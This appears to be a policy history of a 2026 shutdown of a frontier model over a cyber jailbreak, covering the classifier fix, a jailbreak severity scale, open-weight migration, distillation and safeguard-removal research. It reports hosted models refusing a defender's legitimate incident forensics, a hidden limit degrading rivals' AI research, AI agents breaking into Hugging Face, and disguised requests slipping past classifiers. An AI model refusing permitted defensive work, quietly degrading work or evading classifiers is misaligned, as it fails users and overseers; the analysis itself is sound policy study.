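The classifier works by widening what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Suppose a classifier scores the danger of each request from 0 to 100, and gives 80 to a request to build an attack and 40 to a request to repair some code. A disguise would lower either score by 25 points.

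| | Undisguised | Disguised | Blocked at 60 or above | Blocked at 30 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an attack | 80 | 55 | Only if undisguised | Always |
| Repair some code | 40 | 15 | Never | Only if undisguised |

The disguised attack gets through with the limit at 60, but with the limit at 30 it gets only some help with repairs, which is roughly how Anthropic described Amazon's result. At the lower limit, people who ask openly for the same help are refused. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with its largest margin yet, and the new classifier blocked still more harmless coding requests because it also had to catch the disguised attack.

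Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
2. **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack.
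4. **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

On this scale, Amazon's technique would score low for capability gain, since weaker models matched it, and probably low for breadth. Its ease is debatable, because the prompts were simple but the researchers then had to do several steps by hand. Discoverability began low and rose sharply once the press described the method, so the dispute accounts for part of the score. The capability-gain criterion closely resembles the marginal-risk test the government adopted for open-weight models in 2024. It is also the argument Anthropic made on 12 June, so outsiders have reason to want a say in the scale before regulators adopt it.

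The main addition for outside researchers was a HackerOne programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, with staff watching the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, its own engineers to work beside the official testers, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Much of this extended earlier cooperation. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This appears to conflict with the official's account of rejected fixes, although safeguards can be strong overall and still fail to block one technique.

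### What the signatories got

| What the letter asked | What had happened by July |
|---|---|
| Lift the order | Lutnick lifted it on 30 June |
| Base rules on scientific evaluation, with outside input | Government agencies tested the safeguards but published no standard; companies began drafting a severity scale |
| Make rules democratically | Officials acted through private letters to one company |
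| Enforce rules openly and fairly, with time for repairs | Anthropic had 90 minutes, by its account; GPT-5.5 stayed available |
| Restrict no more than safety requires | A worldwide ban gave way to a filter against one technique, which also blocks harmless work |

The administration's framework was the executive order of 2 June, which invited companies to share models before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it, a threat that makes the process less voluntary than it looks. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. He pointed out that the bureau that stopped Fable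 5 was allowing the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

Moussouris was only partly pleased. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that the new classifier sent coding and debugging requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. She expected other American companies to tighten their filters to avoid a similar order, and compared the result to the weak ciphers that browsers shipped in the 1990s.

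In June she had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in the report, and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic did block the technique, so she was wrong on the first point, unless "meaningfully" is read strictly. She was right on the second, as Anthropic's own warning about benign requests confirms. The later loosening in Fable 5.1 suggests that some of the damage was temporary.

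### Whether the letter helped

The signatories had no access to the model on 12 June, and the settlement gave them most of what they wanted. But the version they ended up with was stricter than the 9 June one, which they already thought too strict. They had asked the government to stop restricting the model, and the settlement moved part of the restriction into the model itself.

The letter plays little part in accounts of how the order came to be lifted. Axios' reconstruction of the 18 days, which draws on a US official, mentions the letter as a rebuttal of Amazon's claims but attributes the lifting to Anthropic's repeated fixes and the approval of agency heads, one after another. When Lutnick announced the decision, he credited two weeks of work with Anthropic. None of the officials quoted in these accounts cites the letter or uses its arguments as a reason for lifting the order. Their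 only recorded response to the experts was to call Moussouris a radical.

The letter may also have gone to the wrong people. The signatories wrote only to Lutnick and Cairncross, although Bessent had taken Jassy's warning and joined the calls with Amodei. Amodei's arguments had not persuaded Cairncross on 12 June. Cairncross was by then quarrelling with Bessent over the Treasury's part in AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). An outside argument for lifting the order might therefore have been useful to him, but nothing indicates that he used it.

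Officials moved toward the experts' position on one point. They had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they accepted safeguards that stop one known technique nearly every time. The experts had argued that perfect resistance was impossible, but they may not have caused the change. Anthropic had argued the same since the launch, and its engineers were the ones who met with officials.

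The government would probably have restored the models without the letter. Sacks was already calling the problem easy to solve the weekend the letter came out. Anthropic had strong reasons to give officials what they wanted, especially since an unresolved ban could have wrecked its planned share listing. Foreign governments, members of Congress and a paying customer with a lawsuit were all pressing for a change or an explanation in the same two weeks. At most, the evidence supports the claim that nearly 150 specialists made it harder for officials to hold out for a perfect safeguard or leave the ban in place indefinitely by publicly denying that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous.

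The signatories can claim even less credit for the process for future models. Anthropic had asked for a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process two days before they did, and Senator Mark Warner called for a similar law, so the idea did not depend on them. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. But when a Republican congressman asked about the agency's approach to rules and enforcement, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

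## Moving to open-weight models and the campaign to protect them, 2026

The 18 days without Fable 5 gave its users a reason to want a model that no government could switch off. Palazzolo reported in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that developers and executives felt "burned" after building on a model that vanished within days of its release. Reece (2026), an independent developer, thought the episode might be "an argument for open weights". Use of open-weight models rose steeply that summer, but the shutdown probably caused only a small part of the increase.

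### How many users moved

Vercel sells a gateway that software teams use to send requests to many companies' models. The table combines figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

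| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | – |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | Fable 5 offline from 12 June; GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, available from 16 June |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | Fable 5 back on 1 July; Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot, released on 16 July |
| August | 56% | – | – |

The data company Databricks reported similar growth, with open-weight models rising from 7.3% of business customers' tokens in July to 30.9% in November (Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, 2026). Chinese models, many of them open-weight, handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, another gateway, in the week to 22 November (Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026).

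It is easy to read too much into these numbers. Lambert (2026) called every measurement of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?*. Gateways attract teams that like to switch models, since switching on Vercel's gateway takes one changed line of code. The shift was much smaller in a broader sample, businesses that buy AI through the payments company Ramp. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that 6.1% of them paid for services that run open models in July, up from 4.5% in January, and that Ramp's economist had not yet seen a drop in spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

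Vercel's shares also count only tokens that four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI, served from their own systems. This undercounts open-weight models by leaving out copies that American firms host. It also means the typical user in the table switched from one hosted model to another. DeepSeek can change or withdraw its service just as Anthropic can, although its customers could then look for the same weights elsewhere. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) predicts that companies will keep adopting open models faster than they learn to run them.

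Some developers have moved to open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted more than 151,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026.

### Price, quality and restrictions

Three comparisons suggest that price and quality mattered more than the shutdown.

The first is timing. Chinese models had led OpenRouter for 30 weeks by late November, so their lead began around the start of May, before Fable 5 existed. The open-weight share on Vercel's gateway was 28.4% on 24 June, twelve days into the shutdown, almost exactly the June average. The largest monthly increase came in August, weeks after Fable 5 returned.

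If restrictions had driven customers away, Anthropic should have lost the most, but its share of Vercel's tokens slipped only from 32% in June to 30% in July. Google, whose models no order had restricted, fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July. Most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek. Much of this was consumer work such as personal assistants, where a cheap model is good enough, and DeepSeek's cheapest model cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token.

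Firms that explained their moves mostly cited cost and how well a model suited their work. Thomson Reuters shifted document review from Claude to a model it had adapted from Qwen, and its technology chief said companies didn't need ever larger and more expensive models. The legal software firm Harvey built its new model on Kimi K3 and reported that the new model beat Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. Gizmodo, citing the *Financial Times*, attributed Fable 5's slow adoption to its price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

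When Fable 5 returned, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway went back to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Vercel concluded that the work had returned with different customers. That may be so, but the figure doesn't show how many of June's users left for good, because the model had been available for only four days that month. If 100 teams tried it then and all of them came back alongside 900 newcomers, nine in ten would still be new.

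GLM 5.2 also makes it harder to tell how much the shutdown drove users to open-weight models. It came out four days into the shutdown at about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8, and its daily use grew about fiftyfold by the end of June. Some of those users had surely just lost Fable 5, but a cheap new model of that quality would have attracted customers anyway.

### A refusal in the middle of an attack

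Restrictions were clearly the cause of a move to open-weight models in one well-documented case. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later acknowledged that a combination of its models had driven the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. Hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, blocked the requests.

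The team ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines instead and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. No attacker data or stolen credentials left the company. The team advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. But it also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and the facts support the advice regardless of the company's opinion. Anthropic's vetted tiers now cover incident response, but the company aims to decide on applications within two days, which is too slow for a firm that applies on the morning of an attack.

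### What a backup costs

Alex Stamos, who organised the June letter, told Hendrix that companies would now keep at least an open-weight backup because they could no longer rely on American providers for anything critical. He said systems would have failed all over the world if the government had pulled Opus 4.8 instead of the four-day-old Fable 5. Most companies cannot switch models automatically, and those that can have rarely adjusted their prompts for the substitute or tested the switch.

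He credited the idea to Niels Provos, a retired engineer who built much of Google's security infrastructure. Provos (2026) goes further in *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs*. He wants companies to run their products on open-weight models and use frontier models only for work that can tolerate interruption, such as testing and generating practice data. A provider can change a hosted model's price, refusals or availability even when the customer's code stays the same. The hidden limit on AI research bothered him most. He compared it to a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, quietly producing faulty programs for rivals. Even after Anthropic reversed course, he kept Fable 5 away from any code where sabotage would matter.

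The price of an open-weight backup depends on how good it has to be. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that in September the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on one index and cost 60% as much, so near-frontier quality was not especially cheap. Stamos said GLM 5.2 was too large for ordinary home hardware but cheap to use through American hosting companies. A reader of Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that four small desktop AI machines could run GLM 5.2. Another reader wondered whether a small team without a large server was "flapping in the breeze".

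A firm can work out roughly what a backup is worth. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that it loses its main model for 18 days, each day costs it $50,000, and the backup can do 80% of the work:

$$0.05 \times 18 \times \$50{,}000 \times 0.8 = \$36{,}000\ \text{a year}.$$

That would pay for some testing and a hosting contract, but probably not for a team to maintain its own servers. The figure would be much higher for a bank, while for a three-person start-up, changing providers in a hurry might be cheaper.

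### The letter of 24 July

The alternatives soon faced possible restrictions too. Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading American models, and on 20 July Axios reported that officials were seeking ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese ones. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the options as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively have blocked Americans from accessing their technology without a licence.

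Four days later 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also argued that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The June shutdown had illustrated the last point, although the signatories didn't mention it.

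They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of a published model and modified copies are hard to trace. They proposed aiming protections at "real and demonstrated harms". But evidence of harm may come too late to reverse the release, as NTIA had acknowledged in 2024.

The letter had 77 signatory organisations by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's copy (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these leaders in closed models would gain most from a crackdown. Lichtenberg (2026) notes that OpenAI had also warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. OpenAI and Google had signed by 27 July, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei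 says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Amazon, whose researchers' report had led to the June order, also signed.

### Whose letter it was

The signatories were all organisations, and many had money at stake. Shepard (2026) observed that wider use of open models means more chip sales for firms like Nvidia. A month after the letter, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3 on their clouds, and was asking for up to 30% of the revenue. Nvidia had reportedly agreed to buy Hugging Face, another of the first 25 signatories, for $12.9 billion. Most of the other signatories were software companies that buy AI and want it to be cheaper.

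By the test this history has used so far, the July letter was company lobbying. A company's signature shows only what its management wants, and a Microsoft engineer who disagreed with the letter had no way to show it. The security experts in June had risked their own reputations, as did the 1,324 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei signed, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development.

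Some professional users were represented on the list by their firms, including Corridor, where Stamos works; Tolmo, whose Matt Suiche had complained about Fable 5's filters; Lambert's Interconnects AI; and the research group EleutherAI. Their interests overlapped with Nvidia's on the question of a ban. The letter's request for more computing power for researchers and start-ups was closer to their concerns, though meeting it would also increase chip sales.

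Independent commentators and groups gave different reasons. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought it reasonable to fear limits on open models after what had happened to Fable 5. The digital-rights group Access Now based its case on people rather than American leadership. Its contribution, *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), looks at projects in which openness gives people more say over AI. Mozilla, which signed the letter, has its own examples, such as a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Neither project would interest a cloud company much, and a ban aimed at Chinese models might not affect either.

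### Distillation

The letter also defended distillation, which surprised Willison. A developer who distils a model

1. sends a stronger model a large number of prompts;
2. records its answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them;
3. trains another model to produce similar output.

This takes far less computing power than training from scratch and doesn't require a copy of the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely do it with their own models, but doing it with somebody else's is disputed.

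In late July, the White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar. From August, allegations of large-scale distillation also raised fears that Washington would put Chinese developers of open-weight models on the Entity List, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

In a reply to the letter that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei argued that distillation lets Chinese developers partly evade the limits on chip sales. He thought distillation could bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found this objection to distillation hard to accept from an industry that authors had sued for training on pirated books.

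In October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude and responded with technical limits. One stops users, including ordinary customers, from editing a conversation's history. According to Zhou, such edits could help users extract the model's reasoning.

Rules on distillation matter to people who want to leave frontier models, because Provos's exit plan is small-scale distillation. He tells teams to save every answer and reasoning trace they get from those models and use them to train cheaper open-weight models for particular jobs. A narrow tool for one step of a security test may not be the kind of competing model that Anthropic's terms forbid, but a broad ban on distillation could apply to it as well as to Moonshot. The signatories asked for targeted laws for this reason, and Amodei agreed with them on that point.

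### The case for limits

Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban. He wrote that forbidding legitimate American businesses to use Chinese models would protect his company from competition but would not stop attacks, because criminals are unlikely to be among those businesses. He wanted to keep advanced chips from China, deter large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

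He rejected two of the letter's claims, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The Hugging Face case supports the signatories on cyberattacks, where defenders can act within hours, but it provides little evidence about pandemics.

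A team led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI built TamperBench, a standard set of simulated attacks that modify a model to remove its safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning it. The team was able to tamper with all 21 popular open-weight models it tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said that current defences can't guarantee that a released model will stay safe if someone modifies it.

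The result is strong evidence that safeguards can be removed, but it doesn't measure the marginal risk of the models without them, which was the government's test in 2024. Hossain's colleague Sirisha Rambhatla added that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models, and called open weights essential to research and accountability.

The study also points to a problem with Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike. If two models could both help someone make a pathogen, the closed one might pass because its classifier blocks such requests. The open one would fail, because a fair test would have to assume that users will remove its safeguards. Equal testing could therefore keep the most capable open models off the market without an explicit ban. Amodei hoped new training methods might make open models safer, and his company was working on one.

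There are few options for models already published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls still work only at certain chokepoints. Bruce Schneier thought any ban would at best delay the problem, because open models were less than a year behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). In September, Mozilla estimated the gap at about four months.

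### What Washington decided

On 4 August the White House showed the leading AI companies its framework for testing new models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which companies would submit voluntarily. American open-weight models are exempt, though the government might review them later if their abilities jump. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

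By mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation, and the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on the practice. Zhou describes a narrower approach that relied on procurement bans, companies' own technical defences and support for American open models. Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

The June shutdown had already made dependence a political issue abroad. Provos quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warning that it is never good to have only one option.

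### Whether leaving moved policy

Users' departures put little pressure on Anthropic. It collected 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) found business customers paying premium prices despite the backlash over cost and restrictions. The users who left were mostly doing low-cost work, and Anthropic had no model at the low end of the market that could lose business.

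The exemption for American open-weight models came 11 days after the July letter, but the letter may not have caused it. The administration had been encouraging open weights for a year, and Xinhua gives no reason for the exemption. The companies' more urgent worry was a limit on Chinese models. The outcome on that issue closely matches what officials were reportedly considering four days before the letter, when they already wanted to avoid a sweeping ban and were looking at purchasing rules. At most, the campaign probably helped keep them to that plan.

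Migration may have done more than the letter, because it meant that blocking Chinese models would disrupt American businesses. By June about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in production. But the migration had also put a ban on the agenda. In the 1990s the customers who turned to foreign encryption were mostly abroad, out of Washington's reach, and their leaving was an argument for loosening the rules at home. In 2026 many of those turning to Chinese models were American companies, and officials could respond by trying to stop them from using the models.

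They could close only part of it. A company that calls Kimi K3 on someone else's servers could lose access to it through an order like the one in June, but Hugging Face has its own copy of GLM 5.2.
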